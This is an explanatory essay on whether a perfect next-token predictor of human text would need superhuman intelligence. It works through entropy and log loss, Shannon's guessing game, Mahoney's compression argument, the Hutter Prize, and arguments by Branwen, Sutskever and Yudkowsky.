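# Whether perfect next-token prediction of human text would require superhuman intelligence

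## What next-token prediction is and what a perfect predictor would be

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. Today's chatbots begin as language models. Before training them to answer questions or write code on request, developers run them over trillions of words, mostly from the web, and after each guess adjust the program so that it would have given the actual next word a higher probability. This first stage produces a base model. Later training on instructions, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions is called post-training.

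People wrote most of the text in the first stage, and observers have drawn opposite conclusions from that. One is that a program that learns to reproduce human writing can at best write like humans, so its ability should level off near theirs. The other is that the task has no such limit. To predict what someone will write next, an ideal predictor would have to work out who is writing, what they know, how they reason and what is happening in the world they describe, and doing this well enough might take more intelligence than writing the text did. Much of the disagreement comes from the words "perfect" and "superhuman", which each have several meanings. The argument for the second conclusion is false, empty or interesting depending on which meanings are used.

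### Tokens and whole documents

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, while words in other languages are split into more pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. They also imagine a model that, given the opening "so long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model itself produces only a list of probabilities like this one. To generate text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

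A system that only ever deals with the next token may seem bound to be short-sighted. The chain rule of probability shows why it need not be. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁ t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of the same textbook, works through an example of this with a very crude model. The model predicts each word from only the previous one, using probabilities estimated by counting word pairs in 9,332 queries to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. It gives a probability of 0.25 to a query starting with "I", 0.33 to "want" after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English", and 0.68 to the query ending after "food". Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.000031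 for "I want English food".

Conversely, any probability distribution over whole sequences corresponds to some next-token model (*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, 2026). So a model with the right next-token probabilities everywhere also has the right probability for every complete document, and for every possible ending of a detective story given its first chapter.

### Log loss, entropy and the gap between them

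Training reduces the model's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms and the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.) The loss is one bit if the model gave the token a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and about ten bits for one in a thousand. It is zero if the model gave the token a probability of one, and infinite if the model gave it a probability of zero.

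Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses on the separate tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. The restaurant query has a total loss of about 15 bits, and nearly ten of those come from the single word "English", since the guide's users seldom asked for English food. The average over the five predictions is about three bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. Here it is about 8, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin also report how much context helps models of this simple type. They trained three of them on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 without any context, 170 with one preceding word and 109 with two, a fall from 9.9 to 6.8 bits per word.

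Average loss has a minimum, which a race between eight horses can illustrate. One horse wins half the time, the next a quarter, then an eighth and a sixteenth, and the remaining four each win one race in 64. A forecaster who knows these chances loses two bits per race on average, and nobody can do better without further information. This minimum is the entropy of the race. A forecaster who knows nothing about the horses and gives each a one-eighth chance loses three bits. The additional bit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using the wrong probabilities instead of the right ones.

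For text, let D be the true distribution over documents and M the model's. For any document x,

−log M(x) = −log D(x) + log [D(x) / M(x)]

Averaging both sides over documents drawn from D gives the identity on which the rest of the subject depends:

expected loss = entropy of D + KL divergence of M from D

The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when M and D agree. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses the identity to connect prediction to file compression. Any model can be turned into a code whose average file length is at most the entropy plus the model's KL divergence plus two bits. For practical purposes, a model's loss on a document equals the size to which the model could compress it.

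Training can reduce only the KL term, or excess loss, because entropy is a property of the texts. A measured loss is the sum of the two, and for natural text we can't separate them because nobody knows D. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) gets around this by training models on an artificial language, generated by a very large probabilistic grammar extracted from real sentences, so that the researchers could compute the true probabilities and compare them with the models' predictions. For human writing, there are only estimates of the entropy.

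### A text made of coin flips

Suppose a text consists only of reports of fair coin flips. The calibrated ideal predictor gives the true probabilities for the next token given the preceding text, so here it gives one half to each outcome. It loses exactly one bit per flip, however long the text is, and its excess loss is zero. A predictor that gives 0.9 to heads every time loses 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.3 when it is wrong, an average of 1.74. From the text alone, a superintelligence could do no better than a schoolchild who knows that coins are fair, because averaging less than one bit would require some other source of knowledge about the flips. Getting to zero would require knowing each outcome in advance.

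Now suppose that half of all such documents report real flips and the other half report flips that the writer made up. People who invent random sequences tend to switch too often, so suppose the inventors repeat the previous outcome only one time in four. After the first flip, the ideal predictor assigns a probability of 0.375 to a repeat, the average for the two kinds of writer. If the outcome then switches five times in a row, the probability that the writer is an inventor rises to 88 per cent by Bayes' rule, and the predictor assigns 72 per cent to another switch. If the outcome instead repeats five times in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 that the flips are real, and the prediction settles close to one half. Over a long document, the loss approaches 1 bit per flip for an honest reporter and 0.81 for an inventor. Which kind of writer produced the document is a hidden state, meaning that it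 affects the text but is never stated there. A predictor can achieve the lowest possible loss only if it in effect infers that state. The case for superhuman prediction applies the same reasoning to text written by chemists, novelists and liars.

Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that an ideal model recovers the distribution of text, which can differ from the distribution of events in the world. In the coin example, if people write "heads" more often than coins land heads, the right next-word prediction leans towards "heads" even when the coin is fair. The paper also cites a finding that language models describe bananas as green too readily, which is consistent with writers not mentioning things in proportion to how often they occur. A perfect predictor of text may well need to know that bananas are mostly yellow and that coins are fair, but its predictions would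 still follow what people write.

### Four things "perfect" can mean

The simplest way to predict text perfectly is to recite a corpus that the model has already seen. A lookup table can do this, given enough storage. Something close to such a table exists. Jurafsky and Martin describe the infini-gram project, which looks up word sequences of any length in corpora of up to five trillion tokens. The same few words may occur in several places with different continuations. In the works of Shakespeare, for instance, six different tokens follow "It cannot be". *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) explains that a model that fits its corpus completely ends up predicting such continuations in proportion to their frequencies. If the context is long enough to make every passage unique, the loss falls to zero. On a new document the same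 table is useless, because it gives a probability of zero to any sentence it does not contain, and the first such sentence makes the loss infinite. Researchers therefore test models on text kept out of the training data, and a leak of test sentences into that data makes a model look better than it is.

A perfect predictor can also mean one with zero loss on unseen text. Jurafsky and Martin use "perfect" in this sense when they write that a perfect model would guess each next word correctly, "assigning it a probability of 1". This would take more than intelligence, because the predictor would have to know the results of coin flips, the random characters of a password in a configuration file and the name that a novelist picked for a minor character, even when no reasoning could infer them from the text so far. Such a predictor would certainly be superhuman, but it would need clairvoyance, so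 conclusions about it don't apply to anything that could exist. Zero loss is possible only where the context determines what follows, as it does for the answer to a sum.

The calibrated ideal predictor's loss equals the entropy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result behind this, that nothing predicts data better on average than the process that produced them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a looser notion of an ideal language model, in which all text sampled from the model would pass as natural language. A model with the true probabilities would meet this standard, but a model can also meet it without them. For example, a program that could produce only unremarkable emails would pass, even though it would be terrible at predicting a physics paper.

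To assign the true probabilities, a predictor must correctly infer every hidden state that affects the text, in every document, however rare. But the loss is an average, so a rare failure can have almost no effect on it. Suppose a model is ideal except on one token in a million, where the text gives the result of a long and difficult derivation that follows from what came before. The ideal predictor gives that token a probability of 1, and the model gives it one in a thousand. This failure adds about ten bits of loss per million tokens, or 0.00001 bits per token, which is far too little to notice in an average. A model can therefore be nearly perfect by the measure used in training and still lack exactly the abilities that make perfect prediction impressive.

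The remaining meaning, the best efficient predictor, is the one with the lowest loss among all predictors that run within some realistic time budget. Finzi and colleagues define a closely related quantity, time-bounded entropy. Among all programs that can evaluate and sample texts within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises its own length in bits plus its expected loss on the data. The time-bounded entropy is that program's expected loss. It differs a little from the lowest loss because a longer program is chosen only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the bits it adds. The time limit can make an enormous difference. For example, a standard pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of a few hundred bits into a million bits that look like noise. With unlimited computation, a predictor's total loss on those million bits is only about the length of the seed. For an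 efficient predictor, it is nearly a million bits, assuming that such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe.

So the loss of a real model has three parts: the entropy, a gap that no efficient predictor can close, and a gap that better training could close. Nobody knows how large each part is for human text.

A limit on computation and size also makes it meaningful to ask whether perfect prediction requires intelligence. The definition of the calibrated ideal predictor doesn't specify how it arrives at its probabilities, so in principle it could look them all up in a table with one row for every possible context. Shakespeare's vocabulary of 29,066 words allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four words, and for contexts of a hundred words the number of rows has 447 digits. No such table will ever exist, and someone would have to work out its entries first. A predictor small enough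 to build has to compute its probabilities from the context, and we can ask how much intelligence that computation takes.

### Why true probabilities need a population

The mathematics of prediction starts from a given distribution. The formal statement in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, for example, begins "We are given a distribution". It is fairly clear what that distribution is for coin flips and horse races, but far from clear for human writing. What a calibrated ideal predictor of human writing would need to be able to do depends on which distribution is meant.

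The most literal choice for D is the collection of documents that exist today, each equally likely. If there are a billion of them, the entropy of a whole document is about thirty bits, no matter how long it is. A few opening sentences identify the document, and after that every token follows with probability 1. The true probabilities are then those of the lookup table, and perfect prediction is memorisation again. At the other extreme, the context could include the complete physical state of the world when the author began writing. Many of the probabilities would then presumably move close to 0 or 1, and the ideal predictor would more closely resemble the zero-loss one.

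The interesting meaning lies in between. D has to cover documents that people could have written but did not, or have not written yet, and the predictor has to work from the text alone. A reasonable specification would be something like "the pages that a given web crawler will collect next year". Calibration can then be partly checked, because tokens given a probability of 0.7 should follow about 70 per cent of the time. But a single long context will occur only once, so the true probability of its next token remains a theoretical quantity, and some scepticism about it is healthy. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, a paper on measuring such quantities, cautions that it is not clear in advance that languages have a probabilistic description at all. Language also changes over time. The right prediction after "the president of France," changes on the day of an inauguration, and Jurafsky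 and Martin note that statistical models can only approximate natural language for this sort of reason.

Language models are trained on a narrower population of text than "human text" suggests. Developers remove duplicates, filter pages for quality and toxicity, and add books and encyclopedias. Jurafsky and Martin observe that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the resulting data. Each of the developers' choices changes D and therefore the true probabilities. A population of only small talk might contain little text that takes exceptional reasoning to predict, while one with many mathematics papers could contain a great deal.

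### What "superhuman" can mean

In the narrowest sense, "superhuman" means better at prediction itself, with a lower log loss than any person could achieve on the same texts. This ability might have as little to do with general intelligence as a pocket calculator's arithmetic does. The calibrated ideal predictor is superhuman in this sense almost by definition, because no one can have a lower loss and anyone who misjudges even one probability has a higher one.

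"Superhuman" can also mean knowing more than any one person, which is a relatively modest requirement. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Google's Gemini trained on text in 140 languages, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Counting a token as a word, a person reading 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day would need about 230,000 years to read that much. A predictor of text from so many trades and languages does better the more of them it knows, while no single author had to know more than a few. Everything the predictor knows could still be known by some human.

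When people worry or hope about superhuman machines, they usually have in mind machines that reason more deeply than humans. A predictor would be superhuman in this sense if it could reach conclusions that the best human experts could not reach from the same information, even with plenty of time. Neither breadth nor a low average loss implies this ability.

Speed doesn't matter for the calibrated ideal predictor, which has unlimited time by definition. It matters for a predictor with limited time, which may have to process in seconds a paragraph that took someone an afternoon to write. Speed then overlaps with depth, because a system that has to predict in a moment what its author worked out over a week must either think very fast or know a shortcut.

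### The claim under test

The claim can now be stated precisely for a fixed population of documents by people, including documents they have yet to write. *A predictor that gives the true probabilities for each next token, given only the preceding text, would have to predict better than any person, know more than any one person, and on some of the documents reason more deeply than any person can.* The definitions nearly settle the parts about prediction and knowledge, at least for a population as varied as the web, but the part about reasoning is disputed.

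A practical version of the claim replaces the ideal predictor with the best efficient one and adds speed to the list. This version is harder to establish, because a text may call for reasoning that takes more computation than any efficient predictor can do. The lowest loss within the budget then comes from spreading probability over the possible tokens to reflect the predictor's uncertainty.

Both versions concern what a given level of prediction would require. They don't cover whether training on real text rewards progress towards that level, or what such a predictor would write when asked a question. For example, given a riddle that most people get wrong, followed by the words "my answer is", the calibrated ideal predictor would put most of its probability on the wrong answer.

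## How the claim arose, from Shannon's guessing game to large language models

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon measured the predictability of English decades before anyone proposed prediction as a route to machine intelligence. His 1948 theory of information defined entropy, but calculating it for English required the probability of each letter given the letters before it. The available tables covered groups of at most three letters, much less context than readers use. For text made up only of 26 letters and spaces, those tables gave 4.03 bits per letter from letter frequencies alone, 3.32 with one preceding letter known, and about 3.1 with two.

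In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon replaced the tables with a person, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". The subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the right answer, guesses the second letter, and so on. In a passage about a reading lamp on a desk, one subject got 89 of 129 characters right (69 per cent), and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the subject keeps guessing each letter until it is right, and the experimenter writes down the number of attempts. Those numbers contain the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could turn them back into the text.

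For his main estimate, Shannon used samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The subject could see the previous 100 letters, and the first guess at the next letter was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon concluded that the entropy of English, given that much context, is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

He got a range because guess counts don't determine probabilities. Suppose that a subject finds 80 per cent of letters on the first guess and all the others on the second. Perhaps every context leaves the same doubt, with an 80 per cent chance for one letter and 20 per cent for another, which makes the entropy 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60 per cent of contexts settle the next letter completely and the rest leave an even choice between two, which makes it 0.4. Shannon proved that these are the two extremes. If q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on are the shares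 of letters that an ideal guesser finds on the first, second and third attempt, then

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound holds even for a poor guesser, but the lower bound requires an ideal one, who always tries the letters in order of their true probability. Although Shannon pointed out that his data came from people, he was still fairly confident in the lower bound, because rough calculations suggested that it was loose enough to more than offset human error. His sample was also small. His upper bound rose from 1.7 bits with 13 letters known to 2.1 with 14, even though extra context can never increase the true entropy.

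Shannon used people to measure how predictable English is, and he allowed for their imperfect guesses. He drew no conclusions about intelligence, but later writers treated his range of estimates as a target for machines.

### Mahoney's argument from the Turing test

Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if they think solving it would take general human-level intelligence. They modelled the term on "NP-complete", which describes a family of problems where a fast method for solving any one would give a fast method for solving all the others. This has been proved for NP-complete problems, with explicit procedures for converting one into another, but calling a problem AI-complete usually rests on a judgement, for example that nobody could translate novels well without understanding what they are about. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes compression programs, tried to give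 something closer to a proof for text.

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, compared compression with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Both seem to require the same knowledge, since someone who can answer "What are roses?" can also fill the gap in "Roses are ___". In Mahoney's version, the machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the person's do. Suppose people answer a question with A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and the judge knows this. The person's answers then give the judge an average of 0.88 bits of surprise. A machine that always answers A gives only 0.51 bits, so it wins. But the same machine predicts human writing badly, because it gives B a probability of zero and its log loss is therefore infinite. Only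 the true probabilities minimise the loss. Mahoney concluded that ideal compression is harder than passing the test.

That is stronger than the popular version of his argument, in which a program that compresses text as well as people predict it has achieved AI. It also depends on a lenient judge, because someone who could ask the question many times would notice that the machine never says B.

Mahoney also tested seven compression programs. The best needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, well above Shannon's range. He then scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping phrases, whole words, or letters within words, and recorded how much the compressed file grew. By this measure, the better compressors made more use of syntax and meaning. This is modest evidence that better text prediction draws on more than spelling.

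Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, whose last revision dates from 2009, sets out a longer version of the argument. A good compressor needs a model P that gives the probability of any string of text. Speech recognition needs one too, because "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same and only P can favour the first. And a machine that could compute P for every string could also hold a conversation. For any question q and possible answer a, it would calculate

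P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and pick its answers with those probabilities. If P is the distribution that people follow, no judge could distinguish the machine from a person.

The arithmetic is right, but the first step needs a qualification. Any good predictor makes a good compressor, as the previous section described. Mazor and colleagues show that the converse holds if the compressor preserves alphabetical order, so that texts earlier in the alphabet get earlier codes. Without that condition, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert), there are sources of text that an efficient program can compress perfectly but no efficient program can predict well. A compressor can read the whole file before it writes anything, while a predictor has to predict each token from only the tokens before it. In practice this does little to weaken Mahoney's case, since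 the leading text compressors work by prediction.

The more serious problem is his reason for thinking the goal is achievable. He says nobody can write P down, but people must know it implicitly because what they say and write "by definition, follows this distribution". Following a distribution is different from knowing it. A loaded die produces sixes at the rate its distribution gives, but it contains no estimate of that rate. The people in the earlier example who invent coin flips, and repeat the last outcome only one time in four, mostly don't know they do this. Also, no single person writes according to P, which is an average over millions of writers with different knowledge, habits and plans, each following their own distribution.

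Mahoney himself grants that no two people would agree on the probability of every string, that one person's estimates change over time, and that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. He uses the disagreement to explain why people can't compress files, and the overestimation to explain why betting experiments might exaggerate the entropy of English. But both also count against the assumption that people know P. Without that assumption, the argument still shows that a machine with the true probabilities could pass for human, but not that it would be *only* as capable as a human, since it would have to know something about human writing that no human knows. The case for a superhuman predictor starts from this flaw in Mahoney's argument, although he wanted a test for human-level AI.

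His estimate of the scale of the task now looks too optimistic. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a web page from his time as a doctoral student, he judged that the AI problem was close to being solved and would take between 100 million and 10 billion characters of training text. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times the upper figure.

### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

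In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, began paying people to compress Wikipedia. His interest came from a theorem. According to Mahoney, Hutter had proved that an agent seeking reward in an unknown, computable environment does best by assuming the environment runs on the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed. Finding that program is a compression problem. But the theorem is about an agent that predicts the results of its own actions and has unlimited computation, which is very different from a program that compresses an encyclopedia.

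The contest first used 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. In 2020 it moved to a gigabyte, a file known as enwik9, with a fund of €500,000. The size of the decompression program counts towards the score. Without this rule, a contestant could store the whole file in the program and compress it to nothing, as with the lookup table in the previous section. Entrants may use no more than about 10 gigabytes of memory and, according to *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026), no graphics processors.

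As of April 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per character of the original file, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. A new winner would need fewer than 109,685,197 bytes. *cmix-obias*, an entry from the summer of 2026, builds on Orav and Knoll's program and on a later one, cmix-lex.

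Mahoney also runs a companion ranking that uses the same file but allows any hardware. In March 2026, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* listed nncp, a neural network program, in first place with 107,261,318 bytes. By September, tufazip was in second place with 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per character. According to Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, the program uses a small language model that continues to learn as it works through the file. The decompressor repeats the same learning, so the compressed file doesn't have to include what the model has learned. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, each run takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors, and by November a dozen programs that combine several methods could beat tufazip's score.

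The early years of the contest directly tested the popular version of Mahoney's argument. In 2007, Alexander Rhatushnyak compressed the smaller file to 1.319 bits per character. Baldrson announced in a post on the technology site Slashdot, *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, that compression was almost at "the threshold for artificial intelligence", which was 1.3 bits, the top of Shannon's range. Rhatushnyak got below it in May 2009, reaching 1.278 with a program that ran in under a gigabyte of memory and could not hold a conversation. Mahoney wrote in the July 2009 version of his review that none of the common compression methods modelled text beyond the level of words.

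The comparison was unfair because Shannon's figure is for plain prose in a 27-character alphabet, while the Wikipedia file also has capitals, punctuation, user names that are hard to predict and formatting tags that are easy to predict. Mahoney notes that nobody had measured how well people would predict that file. So the episode rules out 1.3 bits as the threshold for human intelligence, but doesn't show whether matching human prediction on the same text would require it.

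The size rule has since become an obstacle. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, praises the rule as a defence against memorisation but objects that it excludes every large language model. A model that is a terabyte bigger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The essay proposes testing models on future edits to Wikipedia instead, since no one can memorise text that does not exist yet. The claim about perfect prediction also has to cover documents that people have not yet written.

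### The last fractions of a bit

Large language models changed the question from how small a program could be to what a very large one would learn. Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published in 2020, the year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, gave the most influential account of why predicting text might be enough. It describes how a model improves during training. An untrained model needs eight bits per character. Learning how common letters and spaces are reduces this to about five. Learning which words exist brings further large reductions, and learning grammar and associations between words brings smaller ones. By then the model produces fluent text and has made most of the possible improvement, but by Branwen's figures it still needs a few tenths of a bit per character more than people, who he estimates need about 0.7.

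Everything the model still gets wrong is in that remainder. It might predict that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or lose track of which characters in a story have died. These mistakes affect few tokens, so fixing them barely changes the average, and better spelling or grammar won't fix them. Branwen concluded that removing the last fractions of a bit requires understanding, and that a model which reached the human score would have to understand roughly what people do.

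The order in which he expected models to learn is plausible, but we can't tell what a model has learned from the size of the drop in its loss. A model could also reduce its loss by a hundredth of a bit by memorising more football results and street names. Like Mahoney, he treated the human score as the endpoint, although there is no reason a predictor should stop there if that score is itself above the entropy of the text.

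### Sutskever's detective and his imagined genius

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the argument famous in the spring of 2023. In a public conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is the criminal's name. Sutskever said a model has to have understood the story to predict that word well.

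The culprit's name in a detective novel is a good example of a single token that can depend on a long chain of reasoning, but it makes up very little of what a model has to predict. If the model gives eight suspects equal probability, the name adds three bits, while a novel of 100,000 words contains about 550,000 bits at Shannon's rough figure of one bit per letter. The model could also improve its guess without reasoning from the clues, because novelists seldom choose the most obvious suspect. Nor is the task beyond human ability, since the author chose the culprit and planted the clues for readers to find, and some readers do work it out.

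Sutskever addressed the human limit more directly that March, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but could not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He said that predicting well means understanding the reality that produced the text, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote it. A model that understands how people's characteristics lead to their behaviour could then, he argued, work out how a person who doesn't exist would behave. One could ask it, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" He expected this to work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

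The first half of Sutskever's answer concerns what a predictor must know, and the second half adds an idea about what we can get it to write. In existing text, the words that follow a description of a brilliant person come from writers of ordinary ability trying to sound brilliant, and a calibrated ideal predictor would reproduce their attempts. Sutskever's proposal therefore needs a network that extrapolates beyond what people would have written. (The 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops the related idea that models simulate the characters they write.) Less than two weeks after the Patel interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued that predicting people's text can be harder than writing it, so human level is an arbitrary place for a predictor to stop.

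In August 2023 Sutskever returned to compression in a lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He said that a sufficiently good compressor, given two datasets together, would use whatever structure they share to shorten both, and offered this as an explanation of why learning to predict one kind of data helps with another.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

By then Sutskever had become less confident about how far this training could go. At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research, and said that models generalise far worse than people.

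Neither statement contradicts what he said in 2023. If perfect prediction requires superhuman ability, it does so however little text there is to learn from. But the later remarks make his claim less promising in practice. A shortage of text may stop developers long before a model's loss falls to the entropy of the text, and a model that generalises badly is unlikely to extrapolate well to a genius who never lived.

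Much of the public argument has been about whether "next-token predictor" is an insult. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to people who think the label shows that language models don't really think. He compares the models with humans, whose ancestors evolution selected for survival and reproduction. According to predictive coding, a popular theory in neuroscience, the human brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet an adult doing a sum is thinking about numbers and isn't aware of predicting anything or trying to reproduce.

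Alexander also cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares positions in effect by rotating the curve. The example supports his point that the training objective doesn't reveal the mechanism a model uses, so saying that a model "only predicts the next token" can't establish that it lacks reasoning.

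The essay doesn't argue that prediction leads beyond human ability, and its comparison with brains wouldn't support that claim. A brain predicts light, sound and pain, which come directly from the world, while a language model predicts what people wrote about the world. Some commenters on Sutskever's first interview with Patel think this difference creates a soft limit. They see human language as a dense record of what people have already found out, which makes it much better training material than random recordings. But the record doesn't cover what nobody has looked at, so a system would have to make its own observations to know more than people do.

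This seems right about evidence. However skilled a predictor is, it cannot learn the result of an experiment from a library that contains nothing relevant to that experiment. The claim is less convincing as a limit on reasoning, because people never work out the implications of much of what they write. A table of measurements may support a conclusion that its author missed, and two papers may together imply something that no reader of both has noticed.

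## The thought experiments: text that no human could have predicted

### Yudkowsky's argument in steps

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether the difficulty of that task is limited to the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. One commenter on the post had met skilled Google engineers who believed that even enormous neural networks would have to stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

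The post consists mostly of examples, but we can put its argument into five steps. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models, and GPT-4 was less than a month old at the time.)

1. Training scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Predicting a particular text can take more intelligence than writing a text of the same kind.
3. The internet contains a lot of text for which this is true, because the words depend on complicated events in the world or in the writer's head.
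4. On such text, a predictor that is only as intelligent as the best human writer has a higher loss than a more intelligent predictor could have.
5. So the difficulty of the task does not top out at the intelligence of the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky adds that the training task is different from the task of being a human, and harder, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit replied at length in the comments. Both accepted step 5 but objected to this addition.

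Step 2 is plausible because a writer often has advantages unrelated to intelligence. The writer can choose what to write about, or may have already seen how things turned out. In Yudkowsky's opening example, anyone can multiply two primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a reader who sees only the product has to factorise it to predict the rest. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* illustrated the difference between simulating and predicting with a coin. A simulated coin only has to land heads half the time, which is easier than predicting how a real one will land. But the example works poorly for a predictor that gives probabilities, because the ideal predictor gives one half to each side, which takes no more intelligence than simulating the coin.

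Yudkowsky also says GPTs have a much harder task than generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network can't tell apart from real ones. A machine that only has to pass for a chemist can make up an experiment and its results, whereas a predictor has to predict the results of an experiment somebody actually did. Christiano replied that a GAN which had to complete a given text convincingly would have an even harder task than a GPT. If the description of the experiment is fixed and the judge knows enough chemistry, the judge will detect a made-up result. So step 2 holds for people who can write what they like or look up the result, but it doesn't show that producing text is always easier than predicting it.

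### Results, news reports and patients

Yudkowsky's most practical examples are the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day. Suppose a paper describes a drug trial and then states whether the patients improved. The author only had to read the answer off a spreadsheet. A reader with no idea gives each outcome a probability of one half and loses one bit. A pharmacologist who is right nine times out of ten, and gives her answer a probability of 0.9, loses 0.47 bits on average. Someone who understood the biology better would lose even less. A commenter on a similar post by Cleo Nardo wrote that if people could predict results sections, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiments.

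The abstract of a paper usually states the result, so predicting the results section takes little more than careful reading. The predictor needs to understand the biology only where the result first appears. Even there, it has to predict what scientists publish, which is different from what they find. If journals prefer positive results, the ideal predictor has to assign them a higher probability.

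A text that no human could have predicted supports the case for superhuman reasoning only if earlier text contained evidence that a more intelligent reader could have used. Yudkowsky says that maybe no human would be smart enough to predict the next event in some news stories. For example, a company might collapse after its published accounts contained signs of trouble scattered over hundreds of pages. A more intelligent reader could have given the collapse a higher probability. But if an earthquake hits a city and no earlier text contains any hint of it, even an ideal predictor can only estimate the probability from how often earthquakes usually happen, because it has no information about the world except through earlier text.

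*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* retells an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that avoids this problem. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. One doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict "fever" well, a model has to work out something about the disease, which the doctors never had to do.

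Suppose, using made-up numbers, that fever follows a cough in 30 per cent of all patients but in 90 per cent of bat farmers. A predictor that gives every patient 30 per cent has an average loss of 1.6 bits for each bat farmer, while one that has found the pattern has an average loss of 0.47 bits. The evidence is in the text, but no author noticed it, so the second predictor has learned something about the disease that none of the writers knew. It is not necessarily superhuman, because a competent epidemiologist would find the pattern in the same files within a few weeks. To be beyond every expert, the pattern would have to be much subtler, or the evidence for it spread over more records than anybody could read.

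### Mistakes, invented words and slow writing

People make mistakes when they write, and a GPT has to predict those too. Yudkowsky compares the GPT to an actress who knows you well enough to play you. She will make the mistakes you would have made, but she isn't necessarily as prone to error as you are.

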